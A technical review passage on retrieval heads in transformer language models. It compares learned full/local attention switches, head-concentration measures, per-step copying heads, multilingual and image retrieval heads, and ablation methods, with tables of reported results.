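| 256 | 6.7% | 0.413 | 0.652 | 0.505 | 0.463 | 0.160 | 0.198 |

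With a 256-token window, the switches replaced 93.3% of full-attention operations. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as over 95%, which its results don't support. Luo and colleagues averaged the ratios of this model's scores to the released model's and got 102.5%. The average exceeds 100% because the GSM8K score rose by a fifth, and without GSM8K it is 99.1%.

How often the model uses full attention also depends on the text. With a 128-token window, it used full attention for 17% of decisions while counting from 101 to 200, and for 39% while summarising a news article in one sentence. MultiNews, which has by far the longest prompts, had the lowest usage of the six benchmarks with a 16-token window and the highest, 10.0%, with a 256-token window.

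### Which heads account for the usage

We can't tell from an average of 6.7% whether only a few heads use full attention. OLMo-2 1B has 256 heads, 16 in each of its 16 layers. The average would be the same if about 17 of them always used full attention or if all 256 used it for one token in fifteen.

To tell these cases apart, Luo and colleagues ranked the heads by usage. Usage is high for a small group of heads, then drops steeply and stays near zero for most of the rest, so it isn't evenly spread. The ranking doesn't give a count of heavy-hitter heads, because they set no usage threshold for that label.

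For three heads, the paper also reports the gap, which is the average number of tokens from one use of full attention to the next. Usage is 1 divided by the gap, so a gap of 1.11 means the head uses full attention on about 90% of tokens. The table shows each gap with the usage in brackets.

| Benchmark | Layer 5, head 2 | Layer 12, head 8 | Layer 3, head 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.11 (90%) | 8.83 (11%) | 428 (0.2%) |
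| HellaSwag | 1.15 (87%) | 22.2 (4.5%) | 1,114 (0.09%) |
| CSQA | 1.12 (89%) | 525 (0.2%) | 4,155 (0.02%) |
| GSM8K | 1.09 (92%) | 56.1 (1.8%) | 10,591 (0.01%) |
| MBPP | 1.07 (93%) | 27.7 (3.6%) | 29,228 (0.003%) |
| MultiNews | 1.04 (96%) | 2.02 (50%) | 269 (0.4%) |

Layer 5, head 2 often uses full attention on every benchmark, while layer 3, head 6 is effectively a local head. On MBPP, where a prompt and its answer together average about 730 tokens, most texts never trigger full attention in that second head.

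Layer 12, head 8 used full attention for half the tokens in news summaries but for one in 500 on common-sense questions. It fits neither description, and any single label would be wrong on some tasks. Luo and colleagues picked these three heads as examples, and the table does not show how common each pattern is.

### What the usage figures measure

The 6.7% figure depends on the strength chosen for the penalty, which is designed to reduce the use of full attention, so it doesn't measure how much full attention language requires. Luo and colleagues trained three models with a 128-token window and different values of $\lambda$. Usage was 53.5% with the weakest penalty (0.0001), 11.6% with the default, and 4.5% with the strongest (0.001).

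The two weaker penalties produced almost the same scores. CSQA was 0.500 in both models, MMLU was 0.404 with the weakest penalty and 0.409 with the default, and GSM8K was 0.440 and 0.429. Full-attention usage can therefore differ nearly fivefold between models with the same architecture and training data, with little effect on their answers. This undermines any single usage figure, but it supports Luo and colleagues' main claim, since the additional full attention barely helped on these tasks. With the strongest penalty, GSM8K fell to 0.373 and MBPP to 0.132, so for this window scores start to drop somewhere between 11.6% and 4.5% usage.

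The paper does not compare the curve over heads at different penalties. A curve just as steep at 53.5% usage would be better evidence that the concentration comes from the model itself and not from the penalty.

The texts are also short, with average prompt lengths ranging from 332 tokens for CSQA to 2,196 for MultiNews. A 256-token window covers about three quarters of an average CSQA prompt, so low usage there is weak evidence about retrieval from 50,000 tokens back. Short texts may affect training too. For the first $w$ tokens of any text, the window covers everything so far, but the penalty still applies. The wider the window, the more training tokens there are for which switching off full attention loses no context, and this may explain part of the fall from 52.7% to 6.7%.

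Another gap is that Luo and colleagues compare their models with the released one, not with a full-attention model that had the same additional epoch of training. They reused the original dataset so that new data would not distort the comparison, but a further pass over old data can still change a model. The GSM8K results suggest that it did, because the score rose at every window size, even at 16 tokens, where the other five scores all fell. A 16-token window is unlikely to improve arithmetic, so the extra training is the likelier cause. The CSQA score, however, stayed below the released model's at every window size. Without a full-attention control, we can't tell how much the switches lowered the scores and how much of that loss the extra training offset.

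*LoGo* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models that use full attention with models that have a learned switch and a 128-token window. All had 1.5 billion parameters, were trained from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens, and were then extended to longer texts. On needle tasks of 64,000 tokens, the model with the switch scored 52.5 and the full-attention model 42.8, so a learned switch need not harm retrieval. But all heads in a LoGo layer share one switch, and a controller holds usage at 50%, so the experiment can't show how many heads need full attention.

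It is also unclear whether heavy-hitter heads use full attention for retrieval. The window in All-or-Here Attention does not keep the attention sink at the start of the text, so a head with nothing to retrieve might use full attention just to reach the sink, although the additional training could have taught some heads to work without it. Luo and colleagues do not report where their heavy-hitter heads attend, so these heads are only candidates for retrieval heads until someone checks.

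### One trained gate per head

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a learned split before All-or-Here Attention. It trains a single gate per head, with one setting for all tokens and texts. It classifies a head as a retrieval head if the model's output changes significantly when that head can read only recent tokens and the sink. Keeping the sink in the local path removes the ambiguity in All-or-Here Attention.

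During training, each gate $\alpha$ blends the two kinds of attention:

$$\text{output} = \alpha \cdot \text{Attn}_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{Attn}_{\text{local}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

All gates start at 1, and the model's own weights stay frozen. The training texts are long book passages in which the group hid ten random 32-word passkeys, and the model has to repeat them at the end. The loss is the squared difference between the final-layer vectors of the gated and original models, counted only at the passkey tokens, plus 0.05 times the sum of the gates. The second term pulls every gate towards 0 unless its head is needed to recall the passkeys. After 2,000 steps, the group ranked the gates, gave full attention to the heads with the highest values and restricted the rest.

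Researchers choose what share of heads keep full attention, just as they choose the cutoffs for retrieval scores. Xiao and colleagues used 25% for Llama-2-7B and 50% for Llama-3-8B, and both models then did about as well on the needle test as with full attention in every head. Grouped-query attention explains much of the difference, since one gate in Llama-3-8B controls a group of four query heads. If 16% of query heads needed full attention and were scattered at random, half of all groups would contain at least one and so have to keep full attention.

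Xiao and colleagues report that their gates found better heads than attention scores did, and that training the gates on passkey retrieval worked better than training them on next-word prediction on natural text, because most words in natural text are predictable from nearby ones and so provide little information about long-range retrieval. The same limitation applies to All-or-Here Attention, which was trained on ordinary instruction data.

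Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Cache Me If You Can*, reached a different conclusion about natural text. Unlike DuoAttention, their method, PruLong, trains on next-token prediction and uses gates that are nearly always 0 or 1 during training. A DuoAttention gate can settle at 0.4, which blends in 40% of the full-attention output during training, but the finished model has to round it to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues gave 30% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B full attention and compared recall on long texts, where the original model scored 95.2.

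| Method | Passkey training | Natural long texts |
|---|---|---|
| DuoAttention | 49.2 | 38.6 |
| PruLong | 65.2 | 91.4 |

Every model in the table has the same number of full-attention heads, so the differences come from which heads each method selected. DuoAttention does better when trained on passkeys, while PruLong does much better when trained on natural text. When trained on a third dataset, of synthetic long-context instructions, PruLong scored only 21.6. Training can determine which heads need the full context, but the result depends heavily on the loss and the data.

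### Heads that switch between local and long-range reading

A fixed gate cannot represent a head like layer 12, head 8, which needs distant text in some places and not in others. Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, studied how common such heads are, without training anything. For each new token, they ask how much of a head's attention falls on a local window of 128 tokens, made up of the first 16 tokens of the text and the latest 112. If $A_{\text{local}}$ and $A_{\text{far}}$ are the sums of $\exp(\text{score})$ over the window and over all other tokens, the head counts as local at that token when

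$$\frac{A_{\text{local}}}{A_{\text{local}} + A_{\text{far}}} \ge \tau ,$$

with $\tau = 0.6$ as a typical threshold. The same head can be local at one token and long-range at the next.

In Llama-3-8B, they found that some heads were local more than 95% of the time, some less than half of the time, and others in between switched depending on the text. To measure the benefit of switching, they replaced full attention with the window wherever a rule labelled a head local. Up to 60% of heads could be local without a loss in benchmark performance when the labels were fixed, and up to 90% when the labels could change at every token. The advantage was about 20 percentage points on RULER and 5 to 10 on LongBench, a collection of more natural long-text tasks.

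These figures fit the other methods fairly well. Fixed labels leave at least 40% of heads with full attention, which is within the range that Xiao and colleagues chose. Changing labels leave about 10%, close to the 11.6% that Luo and colleagues found with a window of the same size. The agreement is weak evidence because the models, texts and rules all differ, but it suggests why estimates of the share of long-range heads vary so much. A head that needs distant context even occasionally counts as long-range all the time under fixed labels, but only at the tokens where it reads far back under changing ones.

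The rule has a practical drawback, which is that computing $A_{\text{far}}$ requires the full attention that the window should replace. Donhauser and colleagues therefore estimate it. They treat the head's scores for the $T$ distant tokens as if they followed a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, which gives

$$A_{\text{far}} \approx T \exp(\mu + \sigma^2/2) .$$

Both $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are computed from the current query and stored averages of the keys, so the estimate takes no more computation for longer texts. For 8,000 distant tokens whose scores have mean 0 and variance 1, the estimate is about 13,200. If one recent token has a score of 10, it contributes about 22,000, the local share exceeds 0.6, and the head counts as local. If its score is 8, it contributes about 3,000, and the head gets full attention.

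If we add one distant token with a score of 12, as a needle might have, its true contribution is about 163,000, far more than that of all the other tokens combined. But a single token among 8,000 hardly changes the mean or variance, so the estimate can miss the case that a needle test is meant to check. Donhauser and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can make it inaccurate. It still matched or beat the best fixed labels in most of their tests, with Qwen2-7B on 16,000-token texts as the exception. Oddly, averages from a text of random words worked more reliably than averages from the text itself.

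Whether the criterion classifies a head as local also depends on the question. When Donhauser and colleagues kept a long document in the prompt but asked the model to describe language models in a few sentences, nearly all heads outside the first layer became local. Yet the ranking of heads by how often they are local was similar across tasks. A head can therefore have a stable tendency to read far back but do so only at certain tokens. Zhou and colleagues found similar variation within a retrieval head. For a needle question, two tokens accounted for 96.6% of its attention. For the word *Galápagos* in a long passage, its attention was so widely spread that about 8,000 tokens were needed to reach 90%.

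The set of heads that need full attention may be more stable in some models than in others. Tang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Attention*, froze a model's original weights and trained a router that sets each group of heads to full or sparse attention once per input. In Qwen3-8B, the same subset of heads used full attention on all six kinds of task. In Llama-3.1-8B, many heads used full attention consistently within one task, but the set changed from task to task, and no head used it on all six.

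## How unevenly retrieval is spread over heads, tokens and tasks

Retrieval scores and trained switches both identify a minority of heads, but they don't establish how small that minority is. In models with about a thousand heads, published figures for the number involved in retrieval range from a dozen to more than 300. Most of that range comes from differences in which quantity researchers sum, how many tokens they average over, and how they reduce a long list of scores to one number.

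### Three measures of concentration

Consider two invented models with ten heads each, whose retrieval scores add up to 100.

| | Scores | Share of top head | Share of top four | Heads that hold half | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | one head with 55, nine with 5 | 55% | 70% | 1 | 5.3 |
| Model B | four heads with 25, six with 0 | 25% | 100% | 2 | 4.0 |

The share of the top $k$ heads is the easiest figure to read, but it depends on $k$. Model A looks more concentrated than model B at $k = 1$ but less concentrated at $k = 4$. Counting the fewest heads that together hold half the total avoids choosing $k$, but it ignores how the other half is divided.

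The effective number of heads uses every score. If $p_h$ is head $h$'s share of the total, the entropy $H$ and the effective number are

$$H = -\sum_h p_h \ln p_h, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H} .$$

When $n$ heads have equal shares and the rest have none, the effective number is $n$, so model B has 4. For model A, the large head adds $0.55 \ln(1/0.55) = 0.329$ to the entropy and the nine small ones add $9 \times 0.05 \ln(1/0.05) = 1.348$. The sum is 1.677, so the effective number is $e^{1.677}$, or about 5.3. Model A is therefore more concentrated than model B by the half-total count but less concentrated by the effective number, because its nine small heads together hold 45% of the total.

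All three measures use averages, which can hide concentration at individual tokens. If ten heads each did all the retrieval for a different tenth of the tokens, their average scores would be equal and the effective number of heads would be 10, even though only one head did the retrieval for any given token.

In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured what share of heads holds half of the total retrieval score in six models that read images as well as text. They took Zhang and colleagues' question-based score for each head, subtracted its value for an "N/A" question, and set negative results to zero. Between 4.4 and 10.2% of heads held half of the total, depending on the model and the task. In Qwen3-VL-8B, when the needle was text, the highest head score was 0.42, the mean was 0.025 and the median was 0.003. Two of the six models belong to the Gemma 3 family,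 in which some layers have only sliding-window attention, so part of the concentration in those two models comes from their design.

### A census of attention in Mistral-7B

Oskin's census of Mistral-7B found attention spread over many heads, which at first seems to be evidence against a small group of retrieval heads. The census measured attention from 102,400 token positions in 100 passages from novels, each 2,048 tokens long. Oskin left out attention to sinks and added up the rest for each of the 1,024 heads. The top 323 heads accounted for half of the total, the top 619 for 80% and the top 860 for 95%. If all heads had equal shares, the counts would be 512, 820 and 973.

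However, these counts could not have been very low. Each head has one unit of attention per token, and sinks took 60% of the total, which leaves about 412 units per token across all heads. Since no head can hold more than one unit, at least 206 heads are needed to account for half of what remains. The possible range is 206 to 512, and the result of 323 mainly reflects that some heads attend to sinks more than others do. The minimum is much lower for a retrieval score because attention to the relevant text is a small part of the total.

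The finding that distant content was the largest category for 490 heads also depends on how Oskin defined the categories. The current token and the 64 before it are split into five categories, while all content words further back form one. Halfway through a passage, 64 earlier tokens fall into the nearby categories and about 900 lie beyond them, excluding the sinks at the start. A head that spreads its attention thinly over the whole passage will therefore have distant content as its largest category, even if it isn't retrieving anything in particular.

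The census shows that few heads serve a single function. The largest category accounted for only 23% of the median head's non-sink attention. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and 1,005 as diffuse. With the nearby categories merged, 191 heads are almost purely local, but 674 still mix local reading with distant content and distant function words. "Local head" and "retrieval head" are therefore better understood as two ends of a range than as separate kinds.

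### Why attention to distant tokens and useful retrieval come apart

To find out which attention helps prediction, Oskin turned groups of 16 heads into simple forecasting rules. Each rule finds the earlier occurrence of the current token that the heads attend to and predicts the token that followed it. In one case, when the text had reached *to pay the*, the heads attended to *the* in the earlier phrase *to tell the coach*, so the rule predicted *coach*.

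Oskin added each rule to a basic forecaster that used only the words of the text, then measured how much more often the result matched Mistral's top prediction. Oskin selected the heads on one half of the novels and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. The table gives the gain in percentage points.

| Where the rule looks | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Where 16 "reader" heads attend | 1.56 | 1.60 |
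| Where all 1,024 heads together attend, without sinks | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| The latest occurrence, without using attention | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Where 16 heads attend, 17 to 64 tokens back | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Where 16 heads attend among distant function words | 0.14 | 0.06 |

Sixteen heads predicted which earlier occurrence mattered better than all 1,024 together, so including the other heads made the prediction worse. The strongest evidence is that 13 of the 16 reader heads were the same in both halves, when chance would give less than one. Oskin chose the number 16 in advance, so it does not show how many heads the model needs.

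The test is also limited to one kind of retrieval, copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Rules that chose the occurrence by matching the surrounding words recovered more than half of the gain without using attention. The distances were short, with a median of 72 tokens in one test and 127 in the other when the heads were right and the best word match was wrong. Oskin did not ablate the reader heads, so the result shows that their attention is informative but not that the model depends on them.

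Even so, the gap between 490 heads and 16 needs explaining. Part of the reason is that attention weights must add up to 1, and some of the spare attention goes to tokens other than the first. Distant function words and punctuation, such as articles and commas, received 17.3% of the non-sink attention, with first-layer heads contributing the most. This attention hardly helped prediction, as the table shows. Oskin concludes that these tokens work much as sinks do.

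Spreading attention also weakens what a head can pass on. Suppose two heads each put 0.3 of their attention on distant text. The first puts all of it on a single name and passes on 0.3 of that name's value vector. The second spreads it evenly over 900 words. If the value vectors of those words have similar lengths to the name's and unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their weighted sum is only about $1/\sqrt{900}$, or one thirtieth, as long as the first head's contribution. Totaling the attention on distant text counts the two heads equally, although only the first passes on anything specific.

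A head that retrieves well can rarely help on ordinary text, where nearby words are often enough to predict the next one. The reader heads' rule applied at only 20% of positions in one test and 10% in the other.

### Heads often agree on which tokens matter

Two groups working on faster attention found a good deal of overlap in the tokens that different heads attend to, though we might expect less overlap if heads do different jobs.

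In *ProxyAttn*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) ran Llama-3.1-8B on an 8,000-token needle test. For each pair of heads in a layer, they took the 1,024 tokens that one head attended to most and added up the other head's attention to them. The totals were low in the first layer, where attention is widely spread, and very high in the later layers they examined. Much of this overlap could have come from a shared attention sink, but substantial overlap remained after they removed the sinks and rescaled the remaining attention. They report that heads differ mainly in how many tokens they attend to and much less in which tokens.

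The group then tested whether they could use one head's attention to select tokens for the others. They averaged the queries and keys of several heads to make a "proxy" head, used its attention to rank blocks of text, and let each original head attend to as many of the top blocks as its own attention required. In Llama-3.1-8B, one proxy was enough for all 32 heads in a layer. The model skipped 69% of the attention computation and averaged 90.2 on RULER, compared with 89.5 for full attention. Qwen2.5-7B needed about four proxies. In the 70B version of Llama 3.1, which has 64 heads per layer, using one proxy lowered the score from 65.0 to 62.2. The method was used only while the model processed the prompt, and every head returned to full attention while the model generated its answer.

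Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More*, found similar agreement between heads during generation. They studied Qwen3-8B working on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, where the prompt is short and most of the distant text is the model's own reasoning. At the 20,000th step, the heads' top 4,000 tokens by attention overlapped strongly across all 32 heads in one layer. They therefore combined the heads' selections into a single list of tokens, with a quarter of the list reserved for recent text, and reused that list in later layers. The first two layers kept full attention.

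Qwen3-8B solved 73.8% of the AIME 2024 problems when its heads shared a list of 2,000 tokens, compared with 74.5% with full attention. TidalDecode, an earlier method that lets each head choose its own tokens, reached 53.3% with the same limit. Sharing the list accounts for only part of that difference. On one problem examined closely, both TidalDecode and a shared list without the reserved recent tokens led to wrong answers.

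Heads can agree on a list of tokens even when only a few of them do retrieval, because these lists are long enough to include the tokens that different heads use. In the toy example with *Mara has the key*, a list of six tokens (the start marker, *Mara* and the last four tokens) covers 91% of the local head's attention and 89% of the retrieving head's. Both heads can use the list, but the local head gives *Mara* a weight of 0.01 and the retrieving head gives it 0.70. Similarly, a list of 2,000 tokens can hold a short needle and plenty of recent text, even if only two heads in the layer use the needle.

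A shared list can still be too short for a head that reads widely, as in the *Galápagos* example from Zhou and colleagues. A version of their system with a fixed limit of 4,096 tokens performed poorly on RULER texts of 64,000 tokens.

### Different heads from one token to the next

Averages over a whole test also hide changes during a single answer. Lin and colleagues applied the copying test at every generated token, using as the needle a random string of characters, which the models could not have memorised. They compared the heads active at each step with a fixed list of the heads that copied most often overall.

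| Model | Heads | Active per step | Active at least once | Active heads in fixed top 20 | Active heads in fixed top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 7.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 12.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

The last two columns are estimates based on the average Jaccard indices $J$ that Lin and colleagues report. If $n$ heads are active and the fixed list has $k$, the two sets share roughly $J(n+k)/(1+J)$ heads. For Llama-3.1-8B, the index fell from 0.351 with the top 20 heads to 0.124 with the top 100. Lin and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that even a longer fixed list misses most of the active heads.

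Their own figures support the opposite conclusion. The index compares 13 active heads with a fixed list of 100, so even if that list contained every active head, the index would be only 0.130, barely above the measured 0.124. The active heads change from step to step, but in all five models at least nine in ten of those active at a typical step belong to the fixed top 100.

The active heads within that pool change quickly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Jaccard index between consecutive steps was 0.28, so only about six of the 13 active heads stayed active for the next token. The count of 238 overstates how widely retrieval is spread because it includes heads that copied only once. The reported entropy of 3.82 corresponds to about 45 effective heads. For Llama-2-13B, the entropy of 4.90 would mean 134 effective heads, which is hard to reconcile with nearly three quarters of the active heads being in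 the top 20.

Lin and colleagues tested whether the heads active at a given step matter more than those on a fixed list by running each step of generation twice. After the model predicted a token, they noted which heads had copied it, discarded the token, switched those heads off and ran the step again. For comparison, they switched off the same number of heads on average, chosen either from the top of the fixed list or at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the step-specific heads made retrieval fail at almost every text length and needle position, while switching off the fixed or random heads made it fail at only some.

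They also varied the number of step-specific heads they removed, using texts of 5,000 tokens. Accuracy fell from 1 to 0 by the time they had removed 20 per step. Once they had removed at least five, about five to seven previously non-copying heads from the fixed top 20 began to copy, which partly compensated but was not enough to keep the answer correct.

The experiment shows that the model needs some heads to attend to the right token when it writes that token. It is less informative about the value of a fixed list, because the comparison favours the step-specific heads. They are chosen using the model's prediction at each step, and the method can switch off a different set for every token. At most steps, switching off a fixed list of 13 heads leaves some of the heads that are copying still active.

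The difference was smaller in a practical test. Lin and colleagues used five heads to pick out passages for questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads chosen at each step gave exactly the right answer 45.6% of the time, compared with 39.8% for a fixed set of five. With ten heads, the figures were 28.6% and 28.0%. In Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better, by 42.8% to 38.4%, and in the other three models the two methods differed by less than two points.

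The group also trained a small network that takes the model's final hidden state and predicts which heads are copying. It reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.80 to 0.86. Some of that success follows from how copying is defined, because the final state determines the next token and a head counts as copying only if it attends to that same token.

These results are compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that 12 heads were active in every test of a Llama-2-7B version. Wu and colleagues measured activation frequency over a whole answer, so a head that copies one token in ten can be active in every test but inactive at most steps. The same distinction between whole answers and single steps explains Zhou and colleagues' claim that the ranking of heads hardly depends on the input.

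### Languages, images and text lengths

A stable pool of heads might still be specific to English text. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) translated the same needles into German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans, hid them in Wikipedia text in each language, and ran the copying test.

| Model | Heads that passed in at least one language | Passed in all five | Passed in only one |
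|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 203 of 784 | 117 (57.6%) | 27 (13.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 183 of 1,024 | 84 (45.9%) | 22 (12.0%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 212 of 1,024 | 88 (41.5%) | 55 (25.9%) |

The lists are long because Patel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01, a tenth of the usual value. A head can pass by copying one word of a ten-word needle in one test out of ten. A head that barely passes in one language could easily fail in another by chance, so the table probably understates how many heads the languages share. In Phi-3.5-mini, most of the heads that passed in only one language did so in English, which may reflect the model's largely English training data.

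Patel and colleagues also looked for heads that work across languages. They hid an English needle, asked for the answer in another language, and credited a head when it attended to the English word the model was translating. They call heads that pass this test "retrieval-transition heads". In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the top 15 retrieval-transition heads were also among the top 15 copying heads in German, and none were in Afrikaans. The top 100 lists, however, shared more than half their heads in every language. The scoring uses another language model to match words between languages, and about a third of the matches checked by hand were wrong.

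Disabling 25 transition heads severely hurt performance even when the task involved only one language. On school mathematics problems in four languages, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 60.7% to 6.7%, compared with 38.9% without 25 copying heads and 52.0% without 25 random ones. Lost retrieval does not explain all of this drop, as the transition heads also seem to support writing in general. On German exam questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong under both kinds of ablation, 64% of the failures without transition heads were incoherent text, compared with 13% without copying heads.

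In models that read images, Li and colleagues compared the top 5% of heads across tasks. The lists for text needles and image needles shared 51% of their heads on average, where chance would give 5%. When the text needle was shown as a picture of the same words, the overlap with ordinary text rose to 79%. The choice of heads therefore depended more on the needle's content than on whether it was text or an image. It also depended on the surrounding context. As the share of images in the context rose from 0 to 40%, the list for image needles kept 72% of its heads and the list for text needles kept 87%.

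Text length also changed the lists. Of the heads selected at 8,000 tokens, 71% were still on the list at 128,000 tokens for text needles and 60% for image needles. The change is larger than sampling noise, since lists from separate sets of examples shared 85 to 98% of their heads in the two models the group checked.

Yet heads selected at one length remained important at another. Li and colleagues disabled the heads selected at 8,000 tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B and tested the model on texts of 100,000 tokens or more. Accuracy fell to 9.1% for text needles and to zero for image needles. Disabling the heads selected at 128,000 tokens reduced both to zero on short texts. The differences between the lists therefore matter less for retrieval than one might expect from their overlap of 60 to 71%.

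### Where retrieval heads sit in the layers

Retrieval heads cluster at certain depths, even though attention to distant text is spread evenly across layers. In Oskin's census of Mistral-7B, distant content received 18 to 19% of the non-sink attention at every depth, and every layer had some heads for which distant content was the largest category. But the 13 recurring reader heads were all in layers 15 to 22 (the model's layers are numbered 0 to 31). When the model successfully read a distant needle, attention to it peaked at layer 15.

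The layers where these heads cluster differ between models and tests. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, Patel and colleagues found 18 of the top 50 copying heads in the last three layers, where an even spread would put about five. The leading retrieval-transition heads were mainly in layers 14 to 23. These positions fit the idea that a model first finds information in a form that depends little on language and later selects the exact words, but the positions alone can't establish this.

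Retrieval may shift to later layers as texts get longer. Li and colleagues compared the image-retrieval heads of Qwen3-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, at text lengths of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. The average layer was 33 for heads identified only at the shorter length and 52 for those identified only at the longer one. The researchers suggest that harder searches need representations that have passed through more layers.

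Because of this clustering, heads picked at random from across the model are not an ideal control for an ablation. In Qwen3-VL-8B, image retrieval succeeded in 55.0% of tests with all heads working. Disabling 58 random heads lowered this to 35.7%, and picking the 58 from the same layers as the retrieval heads lowered it to 22.8%. Disabling the retrieval heads themselves lowered it to zero. Much of the damage therefore came from losing any heads in those layers, and a comparison with heads from across the model would exaggerate the importance of the retrieval heads.

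### Concentration by measure

The percentages below measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. They tend to be smallest when a test requires a head to retrieve the right token at a particular moment, and largest when the test adds up all attention or counts every head that passed at least once.

| Model | Measure | Degree of concentration | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All attention outside sinks | 323 heads (32%) hold half | Oskin |
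| Mistral-7B | Distant reading that helps prediction | 16 preselected heads (1.6%) do better than all 1,024 together | Oskin |
| Six image-and-text models | Attention from the question to the evidence | 4.4–10.2% of heads hold half | Li and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying at one step | 13 heads (1.3%) | Lin and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying over all steps | 238 heads (23%), or an effective number of about 45 (4.4%) | Lin and colleagues |
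| Qwen3-8B | Copying at one step | 20 heads (1.8%) | Lin and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B, extended context | Copying at least one token in every test | 12 heads (1.2%) | Wu and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying score of at least 0.01 in all five languages | 84 heads (8.2%) | Patel and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Copying score of at least 0.01 in any of five languages | 183 heads (18%) | Patel and colleagues |

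## Removing heads to test whether retrieval depends on them

To find out whether retrieval depends on a head, researchers switch the head off and test whether the model can still retrieve. The head's attention pattern alone doesn't show that the model needs it. As in the *Yuki* example, a head may attend to the right words and add nothing towards the answer. Even if it passes the information on, later layers may not use it, or another head may already have supplied it.

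Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, measured how much the heads that read information overlap with those that pass it on. They gave four models several images and a question about one of them. They then ranked each model's 1,152 heads by how reliably the head's attention picked out the right image, and again by how well a small trained network could identify that image from the head's output alone. The two top-100 lists shared only 35 to 47 heads, compared with about nine expected by chance. Switching off heads on both lists reduced accuracy most consistently. Switching off heads only on the attention list had a weaker and less consistent effect, and switching off heads only on the output list was hardly worse than switching off random ones.

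### Setting up a removal test

A removal test involves five choices:

1. Which heads to remove, using a stated detector and examples that the test itself does not reuse.
2. What to put in place of each head's output.
3. Which other heads to remove as a control.
4. How many heads to remove, preferably over a range of numbers.
5. What to measure, which should include ordinary language modelling as well as retrieval.

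The simplest way to remove a head is to replace its output with zero, but this also deletes anything the head adds to every text, which later layers may rely on. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 small, reports that zeroing gave noisy results, and instead replaces each head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. Averaging removes what varies between texts, such as which name a head outputs, while preserving the fact that it outputs a name. The needle has to vary across the reference texts, because otherwise the average would still carry the answer.

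Other researchers change a head's query instead of its output. Park and colleagues, who count Wu and colleagues' masking among these methods, object that this changes where the head attends but can still let it contribute. For example, if the query is zero, the softmax weights every earlier token equally, and the head adds an average over all of them.

Li and colleagues switched heads off both while the model read the prompt and while it answered, because switching them off only during the answer did much less damage. Part of the retrieval therefore happens before the model starts to answer.

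The fairest controls are heads from the same layers, as the Qwen3-VL-8B results showed. Removing selected heads can still have a large effect under this stricter comparison. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tests models on finding a record by its position in a long list while reasoning in writing. A Qwen model got 10.9% right with 128 selected heads turned off, compared with 98.1% when 128 other heads in the same layers were turned off. In a Gemma model, turning off only eight heads gave 44.7% for the selected heads and 87.9% for the controls, although removing fewer than six had mixed effects.

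Removing too few heads can hide a real dependence on them, while removing too many damages other abilities. Li and colleagues varied the number of heads they removed from Qwen3-VL-8B and tested the model on questions about long documents, where it scored 48.2% with no heads removed.

| Image-retrieval heads removed | Accuracy | Answers stuck in repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 23.3% | 1.0% |
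| Top 5% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
| Top 10% | 3.3% | 28.4% |

After the top 10% of heads were removed, more than a quarter of the answers repeated a phrase or character until they reached the length limit. A model in that state has lost more than retrieval, so the fall from 10.0% to 3.3% is weak evidence of how many retrieval heads there are. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this wider damage. Bayram shows the opposite risk, of disabling too few heads, in Mistral-7B. Disabling part of each head barely changed recall when applied to 30 of the 97 listed heads, but cut it by 0.69 when applied to all of them.

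### Needles, documents and written reasoning

Wu and colleagues removed heads in order of their copying scores, highest first, and compared the results with removing random heads. In a version of Llama-2-7B with an extended context, accuracy on the needle test was 63.6% without the top 20 copying heads and 94.7% without 20 random ones. With about 50 copying heads removed, roughly 5% of the total, all three models in this experiment scored below 50%, while removing random heads did far less harm.

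The group then tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on more realistic tasks. For document questions, they used recent news articles, so that the answers could not be in the model's training data, and had GPT-4 write questions about single paragraphs. They also tested school mathematics (GSM8K) and exam questions (MMLU) with a chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before the answer.

| Task | All heads | 50 copying heads off | 50 random heads off | 100 copying heads off | 100 random heads off |
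|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 56.7 | 32.3 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K with written reasoning | 45.1 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 2.0 | 21.3 |
| MMLU with written reasoning | 43.6 | 26.1 | 37.6 | 24.8 | 29.3 |

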